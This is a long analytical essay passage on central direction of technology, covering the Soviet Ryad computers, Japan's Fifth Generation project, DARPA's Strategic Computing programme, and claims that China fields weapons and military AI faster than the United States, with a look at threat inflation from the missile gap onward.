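If central direction works best when the target is known, the Soviet Union should have found it easy to copy a foreign computer. In the 1960s it decided to model a new family of computers, called Ryad, on IBM's System/360. In a 1966 report, the Moscow institute that led the project noted that IBM's machines were already available, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. Several Eastern European countries joined the project.

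The planners hoped that copying would save time and money, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a memorandum from the 1970s. The memorandum described the programme as in "serious trouble", at least three years behind schedule and several years from large-scale production. The apparent length of the delay depends on the starting date. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior Soviet official had leaked the decision about ten years earlier, but the official history dates it to December 1969. The project became public in 1967, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR*.

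Central direction eventually delivered quantity, with factories producing more than 15,000 Ryad computers, which were copies of IBM machines. But *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in an American computing journal, described them as backward by contemporary Western and Japanese standards, though important to the Soviet economy. IBM had announced a new generation in 1970, before Ryad was in large-scale production. A program that takes ten years to copy a fast-changing technology will end up with an old version of it, even if the target was clear from the start.

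### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to overtake IBM instead of copying it. The project aimed to build computers that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The ministry set up a central institute and brought in Japan's leading computer companies. They based the software on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. To run it, they built machines with many processors working in parallel.

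The Fifth Generation Computer Project cost ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). It produced five models of its parallel computer, the largest with 512 processors. This model was the fastest computer of its kind in the world, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

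Hardly anyone wanted to buy the technology from Japan's Fifth Generation project. Tech Monitor reported when the project closed in 1992 that most of the companies had built only single prototypes and never put them into production. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. A June 1992 New York Times article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, explained that the computer industry had changed direction. The approach had seemed wise in 1982, but by 1992 Japan's ability to stick to a long-term plan had become a liability.

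Some participants and scholars thought this verdict unfair. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that the project was meant to do basic research for the whole world, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. Treleaven wrote in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the most valuable part was the planning, which gathered expert knowledge from around the world and passed it on to Japanese industry. Tick (1992) wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers praised the vision and saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. The project may therefore have been worth its cost as research, but it failed to get new technology into use.

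### The American response

Japan's announcement caused alarm in Washington. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describes how Robert Kahn, who headed the agency's computing office, used the announcement to ask for money. In his September 1982 proposal, Kahn called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". Japan was only one reason for the programme that followed. President Ronald Reagan was also increasing defence spending, and Kahn believed that progress in chips, computer design and AI software had made intelligent machines possible.

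DARPA's Strategic Computing programme ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost just over $1 billion. It was an unusually ambitious attempt at central direction, because it aimed to advance a whole field at once and then combine the results into machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. Kahn wanted to fund promising research and see what it made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for specific military products with deadlines. Kahn objected that demanding exact results in advance was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find.

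Cooper won, and DARPA promised the Army an autonomous vehicle, the Air Force an assistant for pilots, and the Navy software for managing battles. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had hired to carry out the plan, all left in 1985. DARPA tried at least eight management schemes over the decade, and none lasted long. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 also disrupted the work. The programme therefore shows central planning under planners who kept changing, which differs from the patient direction that admirers of China have in mind.

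The Army's Autonomous Land Vehicle was meant to scout a battlefield by itself, travelling more than 30 miles at up to about 40 miles per hour. Martin Marietta won a $10.6 million contract to build it. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes its first demonstration in May 1985, when it followed a road for about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace. By November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres per hour (about 9 miles per hour) and could steer around plastic rubbish bins.

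These demonstrations met their targets, but they made the vehicle look more capable than it was. Changes in shadows or light could make it behave differently from day to day. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but would have failed in a car park. Engineers spent up to six months preparing for each demonstration, which left little time to test new research. The Army had never asked for the vehicle, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988.

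The research continued in a cheaper project at Carnegie Mellon University, which DARPA had also paid to turn a van into a mobile laboratory. The van carried computers and graduate students and had no demanding schedule of public demonstrations. In 1995 a later version drove from Washington to San Diego and steered itself for 98% of the way. The Army's vehicle gave the Army nothing it could use, but the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits it with the next major advance in autonomous driving outdoors.

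**The Pilot's Associate.** The Air Force, unlike the Army, was enthusiastic. DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million, and the companies agreed to pay half the cost. Their designs combined five expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, to plan missions, monitor the aircraft and suggest tactics. In a simulation in March 1988, Lockheed's version handled a stuck fuel valve and advised on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, but its developers expected faster computers to close that gap.

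Even with faster computers, the expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and the software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would lead. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not enter service.

The Navy's battle-management software succeeded. DARPA and the Navy set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 the system could do in 90 minutes some planning tasks that had taken 15 hours, and the first of its expert systems was helping to monitor ships across the Pacific. A related prototype went to sea on a carrier group's ship in 1986 but was too slow to work in real time.

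### The planning tool that reached a war

The programme's best-known military success, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), was not among the original three projects. It helped planners move troops and equipment by air and sea. They could edit the list of units and cargo, change the number of ships or aircraft, and run a model to see whether everything would arrive on time.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, a military exercise in November 1989 exposed bottlenecks in logistics. Developers showed officials an early version of the tool in July 1990 and formally proposed the project in November. They built a working prototype within eight weeks, and US Transportation Command had it by the start of Operation Desert Storm, the campaign to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, in January 1991. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional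 Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992), the contractors' description of the system, credits rapid prototyping, in which users and developers work out the requirements together as they build.

Roland and Shiman report that DART contributed enough to the war to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. The claim is hard to check because nobody knows how well the old methods would have coped. The eight-week figure also excludes years of earlier research on planning software. Still, a military command had the tool in wartime less than two years after an exercise revealed the need.

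Like the Navy's software, DART worked with data that the military already kept in an organised form. The land vehicle had to interpret a changing scene through a camera, which was a far harder task in the 1980s. Strategic Computing also improved speech recognition and parallel computers, and the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. But the programme never combined these parts into an intelligent machine. Roland and Shiman argue that a planner can connect components that exist or are within reach, as the Apollo programme did for the Moon landings, but cannot schedule the invention of components that are still out of reach.

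### When central direction worked

The usual examples of successful central direction come from nuclear weapons, missiles and space.

| Programme | Decision | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | President Roosevelt approves an atomic bomb effort, October 1941 | First test, July 1945 | 3 years 9 months |
| Polaris submarine missile (US) | Navy gets approval, December 1956 | First patrol, November 1960 | 3 years 11 months |
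| China's atomic bomb | Party leaders decide to build one, January 1955 | First test, October 1964 | 9 years 9 months |
| China's first satellite | Mao Zedong calls for one, May 1958 | Launch, April 1970 | 11 years 11 months |

These programs produced different kinds of results. Polaris went on patrol as a working weapon, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan within weeks of the first test. China's bomb was a test device, and its satellite mainly broadcast a patriotic song. China's leaders shelved the satellite during the economic crisis that followed the Great Leap Forward, restarted it in 1965, and launched it about five years later.

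The two American programmes took less than half as long as the two Chinese ones. This is weak evidence about which political system is faster, because China was much poorer and the Soviet Union withdrew its technical help in 1960. But the American programmes do show that a democracy can concentrate resources as effectively as a one-party state. The Manhattan Project did so under wartime secrecy, when only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Polaris did so in peacetime, with money voted by Congress and urgency created by the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union.

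### What separates the successes from the failures

A known target, defined earlier as a comparable system already used by another military, only partly explains why some programmes succeeded. China's bomb programme had one, but the Manhattan Project succeeded without one, and Soviet computers were late despite having one. The successful programmes shared a result that their leaders could describe in advance and check afterwards. Leaders could see whether a bomb exploded or a missile launched from a submerged submarine flew, but they had no such test for "machine intelligence".

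A single measure is not enough either, because people can meet it without achieving the purpose. Martin Marietta's vehicle hit its speed targets, but the Army could not use it. The measure at Pearl Harbor was harder to game because the officers who timed the planning work also had to rely on the plans.

The Navy's software and DART also each had one customer who needed the product and tested it early. This helps explain why outcomes differed within Strategic Computing, where the same agency paid for all the projects. But the Air Force wanted the Pilot's Associate and still did not get it, so a willing customer cannot make up for missing technology.

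Money mattered partly because it paid for alternatives. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $13 billion in late-1980s prices, which is 13 times as much as Strategic Computing. Its managers pursued several methods of producing bomb fuel and two main bomb designs at once, so the failure of one would not have stopped the rest. Pursuing alternatives in parallel is expensive, but it avoids the delay described earlier, which occurs when a central authority backs one design at a time. Japan's planners built several machines, but all of them depended on the success of logic programming.

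Funding many approaches can also produce work that is hard to combine. This happened in Strategic Computing, where different laboratories used different hardware, programming languages and standards. Carnegie Mellon eventually took on making the vision software work together, but the vehicle meant to use it lasted only a few more years.

Central direction also looks better than it should because people remember the successes. The Soviet programme to land a person on the Moon had as clear a goal as Apollo, but its giant rocket failed in all four test launches between 1969 and 1972. The programme suffered from a shortage of money and rivalry between design bureaus, which shows that a centralized state does not always run its projects centrally.

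Most of the famous successes also avoided the slowest stage of adoption, which is getting thousands of people to change how they work. A country needs only a few trained crews to have a nuclear deterrent, and Horowitz's theory of adoption treats nuclear weapons as costly but easy for a military to absorb. Computers are useful only when that wider change happens, and the Soviet Union struggled with it. Much of the AI that the PLA and the Pentagon now want, such as software for planning and analysing intelligence, is closer to DART than to Polaris. DART went quickly to one command, but its eight-week timeline does not show how long such a tool would take to become routine across a whole military.

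## Does China field new weapons five to six times faster?

The best-known figure for the speed of China's weapons programmes comes from Major General Cameron Holt, who oversaw contracting for the US Air Force and was about to leave the post. At a conference on contract pricing in San Diego in June 2022, Holt said that China was acquiring new weapons five to six times faster than the United States. He added that, allowing for differences in prices, China spends about one dollar for every 20 that America spends to reach the same capability. His speed figure is not backed by dated records like those that let historians time the Manhattan Project from the president's approval to the first test.

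### How an anecdote became a statistic

*China's weapons acquisition cycle 5-6x faster than the United States* (Lofgren, 2022), a post on a blog about defence procurement, quoted Holt's remark, which began "I would tell you anecdotally", so he was offering an impression. He also implied that the gap had been wider, saying it remained "after gains we've made in the last five years or so".

News coverage dropped the qualifier "anecdotally" within days. Lofgren's blog kept it in the quotation but left it out of the headline. *China Acquiring New Weapons Five Times Faster Than U.S. Warns Top Official*, published by the military news site TWZ, credited the blog with finding the video but omitted the word and described the remarks as "sobering evidence". Fox News' *Pentagon official warns that China is acquiring new weapons five times faster* and Miguel's (2022) *China Far Outpaces U.S. in Weapons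 Acquisition, Pentagon Official Says*, published five days after Lofgren's post, both took the figure from TWZ's article and opened with it unqualified.

TWZ's account gives no list of weapons, no data and no starting point for measuring development time, so nobody can check the figure directly. Major American programmes take about 12 years, so China would have to field comparable weapons in 2 to 2.4 years for the figure to be right.

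Holt's explanation for the gap also fits badly with the case for central direction. He blamed an American appropriations system that he called "centrally and micromanaged". Congress writes each programme's name and phase into law, so an official who runs several programmes cannot legally move money during the year to the one that is doing best. Holt wanted Congress to allow more flexibility and be more patient in its oversight. *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, which the government's auditors at GAO published on 3 December 2026, reports that the armed services also hesitate to let managers of groups of programmes make trade-offs between those programmes. A single authority that could move money freely would remove this obstacle, but so would letting many managers make the choice.

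Holt also complained that the American system is built to field technologies that officials identified four years earlier. Chinese planners also plan years ahead. *Going on the Offensive* (de La Bruyere and Picarsic, 2026) reports that work on each national five-year plan starts about halfway through the previous one. The planners can still react to events. Chinese sources suggest that they sped up a project on chips and basic software in 2008, after Microsoft began blacking out the screens of people who used pirated copies of Windows.

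### A thesis that scores both countries

Eliza Fiorelli, a US Marine Corps captain, made a more systematic comparison in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Comparison of Defense Acquisition Efficiency in the United States and China* (2025). Fiorelli borrowed a scoring method from Lorge (2018), *Comparison of Naval Acquisition Efficiency Between the United States and China*, which had found no standard way to compare how efficiently countries buy weapons. The method gives each country zero, two or four points in each of ten categories.

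For cost, schedule and performance, Fiorelli compared three pairs of weapons: two stealth fighters, two destroyers and two long-range missiles.

| Pair (US / China) | Estimated unit cost | Measure of schedule |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 / J-20 fighters | $118.7 million / $112.4 million | 125.5 / 32.5 aircraft a year |
| DDG 51 / Luyang III destroyers | $1,711 million / $900 million | 1.3 / 2.6 ships a year |
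| Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon / DF-26 missiles | $43.0 million / $20.4 million | 5.5 / 7 years to a successful test |

The United States outscored China 30 to 18, leading in seven categories and tying in two, industrial base and setting requirements. China led only on cost. Its weapons were 5% to 53% cheaper, whereas Holt's ratio would make them 95% cheaper. If Fiorelli's sources converted Chinese prices at market exchange rates, adjusting for purchasing power would probably narrow the price gap further, because a yuan buys more in China than its dollar equivalent buys in the United States.

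The result is weaker than the 12-point margin suggests. The countries tie at eight points each in the three categories that rest on the pairs of weapons, so the whole American lead comes from the other seven categories, which Fiorelli scored by judgement. Fiorelli gave China zero for its procurement workforce, contracting and resource allocation. Fiorelli used only English-language sources and acknowledges that missing Chinese data may bias the results towards the United States.

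The schedule category also doesn't measure how long a weapon takes to reach service. For ships and aircraft it measures output per year. Fiorelli calculated the F-35's rate by dividing all the aircraft in service by six years, which overstates the rate because Lockheed Martin had been delivering F-35s before the six years began.

Fiorelli measured each missile's time from the start of development to a successful test, and the American missile scored better. But China had its missile years sooner. American development began in 2019, nine years after China's, and the missile was still not in service when Fiorelli wrote. The Chinese test date is also doubtful. Fiorelli puts the DF-26's first documented successful test in 2017, but China had already shown the missile in a Beijing parade in September 2015, so it had probably tested it earlier.

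### Three stealth fighters

Comparing the J-20 with its two American counterparts, the F-22 and F-35, directly tests Holt's figure. Fiorelli dates the J-20's entry into service to 2018, the F-22's to 2005 and the F-35's to 2015. The result depends on which date counts as the start of development, and the early Chinese dates are approximate. The number of years from each starting date to entry into service is in brackets.

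| Starting point | F-22 | F-35 | J-20 | US time divided by Chinese time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early studies | 1981 (24) | 1993 (22) | Late 1990s (about 20) | 1.2 and 1.1 |
| Government picks one company's design | 1991 (14) | 2001 (14) | About 2008 (10) | 1.4 and 1.4 |
| First demonstrator flies | 1990 (15) | 2000 (15) | 2011 (7) | 2.1 and 2.1 |
| First aircraft close to the final design flies | 1997 (8) | 2006 (9) | 2014 (4) | 2.0 and 2.3 |

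China was faster in every row of the table, but at most about twice as fast. Measured from programme start, the gap is between 10% and 40%. An analyst could get a ratio of five or six only by counting the American fighters from their early studies and the J-20 from its 2014 flight, which would compare 22 or 24 years with four years.

Part of China's lead probably comes from knowing what it had to match, since the F-22 was already in service when China chose the J-20's design. "In service" may also mean different things in the two countries. The Pentagon declares a system operational when some units have received it and can operate and maintain it, while outsiders learn of a Chinese aircraft's status from official announcements. China's defence ministry said in September 2017 that the J-20 was in service, and using that date would shorten each Chinese time by about a year.

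Both countries fielded fighters before they were finished. The J-20 entered service without the WS-15 engine its designers wanted, and the Marine Corps accepted the F-35 in 2015 with software that could not yet use all of the aircraft's weapons. Three aircraft are also a small sample, and fighters are among the hardest weapons to develop.

### The American average and the missing Chinese one

Major American programmes now take just over 12 years on average from programme start to first delivery of a usable capability, according to GAO's July 2026 assessment. That figure is probably a forecast, because the 43 programmes that have already delivered took an average of 11 years, while the 17 that have not yet delivered are expected to take 12.4. The average for all 60 is about 11.4 years.

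The real average for current programmes is likely to be higher than GAO's. Six programmes have no new delivery date, mostly because of long delays, and GAO leaves them out. Others have kept their delivery dates while postponing the tests and reviews that must come first.

American programmes can move faster when the technology is ready. The F-15EX, an updated version of an old fighter, used the Pentagon's quicker route for prototypes and rapid purchases and reached full-rate production within five years. But 18 of the 40 large programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, which delayed many of them.

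Nobody can calculate an equivalent Chinese average, because China doesn't publish a full list of its weapons programmes or their start dates. De La Bruyere and Picarsic describe 16 long-term technology projects that Chinese planners set up in 2006. The government named 13 and kept three secret, including one on hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. China first tested a hypersonic glide vehicle in 2014, eight years after the project began, and first tested the DF-17 missile that carries it in 2017, 11 years after the project began.

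An analyst who first noticed the project at the 2014 test would count only three years to the DF-17's test. Secrecy can therefore make a decade-old Chinese programme look new. The hypersonic project is good evidence that central planners can stick to a goal through several five-year plans, but does not show that they reached it unusually fast.

An average would also need to include failed programmes. Americans know that the Army spent more than seven years on the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, before cancelling it, and that the Navy cut its new frigate programme from 20 ships to two after more than five years. China has no public auditor that reports such cases, so a list of known Chinese weapons mostly contains the ones that worked.

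The closest substitute is an estimate by Curriden, whose 2023 paper Fiorelli cites, that Chinese programmes "generally seem to take between ten and 15 years". Curriden considers this broadly similar to major American programmes. The Chinese military has sometimes rushed early research, but this has generally led to long engineering phases and slow initial production, as with the J-15 naval fighter.

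### Ships, missiles and money

The best evidence for Holt's view is how much China builds. By Fiorelli's count, China launched 26 Luyang III destroyers between 2012 and 2022, compared with 13 American DDG 51s. China's navy has about 370 ships, while the US Navy has fewer than 300. The Pentagon called the Chinese military buildup "historic" in its December 2025 report (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*).

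Fiorelli found no data on how many missiles each country makes a year, but the available evidence still favours China. A DF-26 unit has 12 to 18 launchers, compared with four in an American hypersonic battery. Missiles are also the only pair of weapons in which Fiorelli judged the Chinese one to perform better.

China may also have overtaken the United States in spending on military equipment. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) describes an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, that China spent $158 billion in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. The lead began at roughly $3 billion in 2022, according to ChinaTechNews' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). The United States still spends far more on defence overall, but a larger share goes on maintaining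 existing forces.

The estimated lead is only about 4%, so a small error could reverse it. *Cost as a Factor in China's Research, Development, and Acquisition (RDA) Cycles* (Dickson, 2022) explains that China significantly underreports its defence budget. Researchers therefore have to rely on outside estimates. The $158 billion is also about half of SIPRI's estimate for all Chinese military spending in 2024, so the consultancy may count items that SIPRI leaves out, or adjust for lower Chinese prices.

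The estimate makes Holt's cost ratio hard to believe as a general rule. If a dollar of Chinese spending bought as much as 20 dollars of American spending, China's purchases in 2024 would match about $3.2 trillion of American equipment. That is more than the roughly $2.4 trillion the Pentagon expects to spend to develop and buy its 104 costliest weapons programmes.

Output and spending are also different from speed. A shipyard that builds ten ships at once and takes five years over each launches two a year. A yard that builds three at once and takes three years over each launches only one a year, though it finishes each ship two years sooner. China's 26 destroyers likewise show how many copies of a design its yards can build, but not how long the design took to reach its first crew.

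Output matters for diffusion because a navy cannot re-equip faster than its shipyards can build. China has an advantage in warship production, but the United States and its partners have produced F-35s much faster than China has produced J-20s. Spending is a poorer guide because it can rise while deliveries slip. In GAO's latest assessment, 46 of the 72 major American programmes with cost data had become more expensive, by about $122 billion in total, while the expected time to delivery grew longer. Chinese budget totals also would not measure how long officials held up contracts during the purges.

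### Why weapons timelines say little about software

Fighter and destroyer programmes take years largely because engineers have to design, test and build complex machines. In two of the American programmes that GAO reviewed, software accounts for only a small part of the cost, about 6% for a new B-52 bomber radar and 11% for a project to build prototypes of a radar aircraft. Developers of AI software that runs on existing computers can skip most of the building. Project Maven, for example, reached its first users in less than a year.

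Software can be slow too, though. The US Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before its head of procurement recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had warned in 2019 that the developers were not acting on users' feedback and that unresolved problems were accumulating. In March 2025 the defense secretary acknowledged that the Pentagon had struggled to stop buying software the way it buys hardware.

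Weapons timelines limit how soon a military can adopt AI that needs a new machine. An autonomous combat aircraft cannot enter service before its airframe is ready, so China's quicker move from first flight to service with the J-20 might carry over to such aircraft. A planning tool for a headquarters that already has computers does not have to wait for new hardware, so development timelines for fighters and destroyers do not show how soon officers will use it.

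## Have rivals' gains in military AI been exaggerated?

News coverage turned Holt's impression into a statistic. The coverage fits the definition of threat inflation, which is describing a rival's capability or intent as greater than the available evidence supports. A wrong estimate is not necessarily threat inflation, since even a careful analyst will sometimes guess too high or too low when a government hides its weapons. A fair test compares a claim with the evidence its author had at the time, not with what historians learned later.

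Planners can also prepare for a bad case without inflating the threat. Suppose analysts think a rival probably has about 50 missile launchers but see a one-in-five chance that it has more than 150. A planner believes that preparing for one launcher too few would do four times as much harm as preparing for one too many. If $c_s$ is the harm from each launcher too few and $c_e$ is the harm from each one too many, the plan with the least expected harm prepares for the number of launchers that the rival has a probability of $c_s/(c_s+c_e)$, here 4/5, of not exceeding. The planner should therefore prepare for 150 launchers, but telling legislators that the rival has 150 would inflate the threat.

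### The missile gap

The best-documented example is the "missile gap", a belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead of the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It followed a similar scare about a "bomber gap", fed by a Moscow air show in July 1955 (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). President Dwight Eisenhower took heavy criticism for playing down the bomber gap. The Soviets then tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs.

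In February 1960, American intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast of how many launchers the Soviets would have, and the Air Force added a higher one. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint an internal CIA history that compares both forecasts with the actual number.

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
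| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Much of this was honest error. Analysts saw the Soviets repeatedly testing their first ICBM and reasonably inferred that they would deploy it widely. But the missile needed enormous support facilities and could not stay fueled for long, so Soviet leaders deployed very few and waited for better models.

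Spy planes had photographed the test ranges but not most of the places where launchers might stand, so the photographs could not rule out launchers elsewhere. By April 1960 a working group had checked about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the main test range. Eisenhower had further limited coverage by stopping the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, out of political caution. The flights over the Soviet Union ended for good when the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960.

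The analysts had one clue that the forecasts were too high. Using American missile construction as a guide, they estimated that a force of 500 ICBMs might need up to 500,000 construction workers, but they found no sign of construction on that scale. They could not explain this, and the forecasts stayed high.

The agencies' interests also shaped their estimates. In August 1960 they again forecast Soviet missile strength for mid-1963. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large missile threat, chose 700. The CIA's director chose 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, chose 200. The Air Force also kept its own list of suspected launch sites, and the committee comparing the evidence had to request it in writing.

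Even the CIA's estimate was more than four times too high, though the agency had no missiles to buy, so bias cannot explain the whole error. The Air Force's response to new evidence is a better sign of exaggeration than its first mistake. In August 1960 the first fully successful spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights. In 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to their estimate that September, but the Air Force still dissented.

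Politicians made it harder for the intelligence agencies to revise their forecasts honestly. In January 1960 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had to defend a lower forecast before senators who suspected that the agencies had changed their method to make the problem disappear. The agencies had indeed begun to estimate what the Soviets intended to build, while earlier forecasts had relied more on what the Soviets could build. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap that year and learned in office that the United States was ahead, according to *Decoupling the U.S. from China would backfire*, a Washington Post opinion piece that sees a possible parallel in later claims about China. Bird and Bird think the United States had probably been ahead since 1959. Americans could see their own rockets fail on the launch pad, while Soviet failures stayed secret.

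### Who gains from a larger threat

Today's claims about China also come from people with something to gain. Military services can cite a dangerous rival when they ask for money, and contractors can do the same to sell weapons. Politicians can blame their opponents for falling behind. Analysts who warn of danger attract more attention than those who report that little has changed.

AI companies can warn about rivals' gains for different purposes. A firm that sells to the Pentagon may want more spending, while a developer may want fewer rules. The Conversation's *Will China win the AI race?* reports that Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, said in late 2025 that China would win the AI race, but later softened his claim, saying America could still win. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, and the United States was restricting those sales.

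Critics of threat inflation have commitments too. The Quincy Institute, which published Michael Swaine's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* (2022), favours military restraint. Swaine writes that most of Washington now sees China as a dire threat in virtually every field. POGO, a watchdog that campaigns against wasteful Pentagon spending, published *China Threat Inflation and America's Nonsensical Plans* (2022). The piece deals partly with intent, interpreting China's missiles and aircraft as a defensive buffer off its coast. But Taiwan lies inside that buffer, so the same weapons would help China attack the island. The piece also describes China's fleet of J-20 stealth fighters as small, which has become less true as production has grown.

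A claim can be true even when the people making it have a motive to exaggerate. The Air Force had such a motive in 1960, but the Soviet Union really was building ICBMs. The motive is a reason to ask for evidence that people without that motive can check.

Christopher Mouton's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (RAND, 2023) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general worries that the Soviets might have better mine shafts to shelter in after a nuclear war. Mouton lists gaps that worry Americans now, including those in hypersonic missiles, microelectronics, cobalt and AI. He argues that treating every difference as an existential danger makes it hard to see which ones matter, though he doesn't dismiss any of these gaps as laughable.

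### Dated claims about military AI

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal". DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) made the claim sound more authoritative than it was, since Chaillan had never run the Pentagon. According to Verdict, he was also listed as founder and technology chief of a cybersecurity company that sells to federal agencies.

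Within days, The Next Web's *China is nowhere near winning the AI race* (2021) rejected the claim, and events in the five years since have not supported it. Leading Chinese models still trail the best American ones by a few months, according to Paul Scharre (2026) of the think tank CNAS. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, according to Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*. Scharre also thinks the United States probably made the first significant use of large language models on the battlefield, in its campaign against Iran.

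Chaillan's longer forecast cannot be proven wrong before 2036. He had also resigned in protest at the slow pace of digital change in the military, and government auditors still find that the Pentagon struggles to deliver technology quickly. His complaint about American delays was therefore much better supported than his conclusion about China.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, was more careful. It warned in its final report of March 2021 that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which sell computing services to the government.

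This warning is hard to refute because it is conditional. If the United States is still ahead in 2031, the commissioners can say the country took their advice. They also wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025. Maven had just over 20,000 users in May of that year, so whether the Pentagon met that goal depends on what "ready" means.

In March 2026, American intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), but this does not mean that China is ahead. They also wrote that China was using its talent, data and government funding to drive AI adoption at scale. The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* reports their judgement that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. China set that goal in its 2017 plan, but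 that does not show it will succeed.

These statements fit the public evidence, but the one on adoption covers China's whole economy and its foreign partners, so it reveals little about the PLA. AI took up much more of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) than of the previous two assessments. That is weak evidence that China sped up, since recent wars in which armies used AI also gave the agencies more to write about. In the 2026 foreword, officials advise caution about assuming that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States.

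Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, has warned against a new "bomber-missile gap" mistake over AI, in which the US overestimates another country's lead. He still takes the technology seriously. In written testimony for a Senate forum, Shanahan (2023) said that AI could come to rival the agrarian and industrial revolutions.

### How a deadline became a headline

The CSET finding that many PLA requests give suppliers three to six months shows how a careful result can become exaggerated as people repeat it. Probasco and colleagues wrote only that such deadlines "might lead to faster iteration and adoption". They also used the finding to argue for faster American procurement. In Foreign Affairs, they wrote that American defence buying had long "moved at a glacial pace".

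The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reported on that article under the headline *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure*. The headline compares Chinese experiments with American procurement, which are different stages of adoption. The same method could make the United States look far faster, since DART's developers built a prototype in eight weeks, while Chinese weapons programmes seem to take ten to fifteen years. Lower down, Hvylya reports the researchers' point that developing autonomous drones is much easier than using them well in battle.

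TechInformed's *Why speed, not spending, will decide America's AI edge over China* goes further. It compares the American average of almost 12 years per programme with Chinese cycles of 18 to 24 months, and concludes that China can complete four to six cycles in the time of one American programme. Twelve years would actually fit six to eight such cycles. More importantly, the article, like Ruzic's, compares cycles of improvement with whole programmes.

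### Chinese writers fear an American lead

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, examines Chinese views of the rivalry through 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined.

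Most of these writers thought China was behind. Some also placed it behind Israel and Russia in practical uses of AI. The first article, from 1988, already called for "some sense of urgency" about American decision-support software. Interest stayed low until 2015, then grew quickly after two events. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which aimed to use robotics and AI to counter the larger Chinese and Russian forces. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

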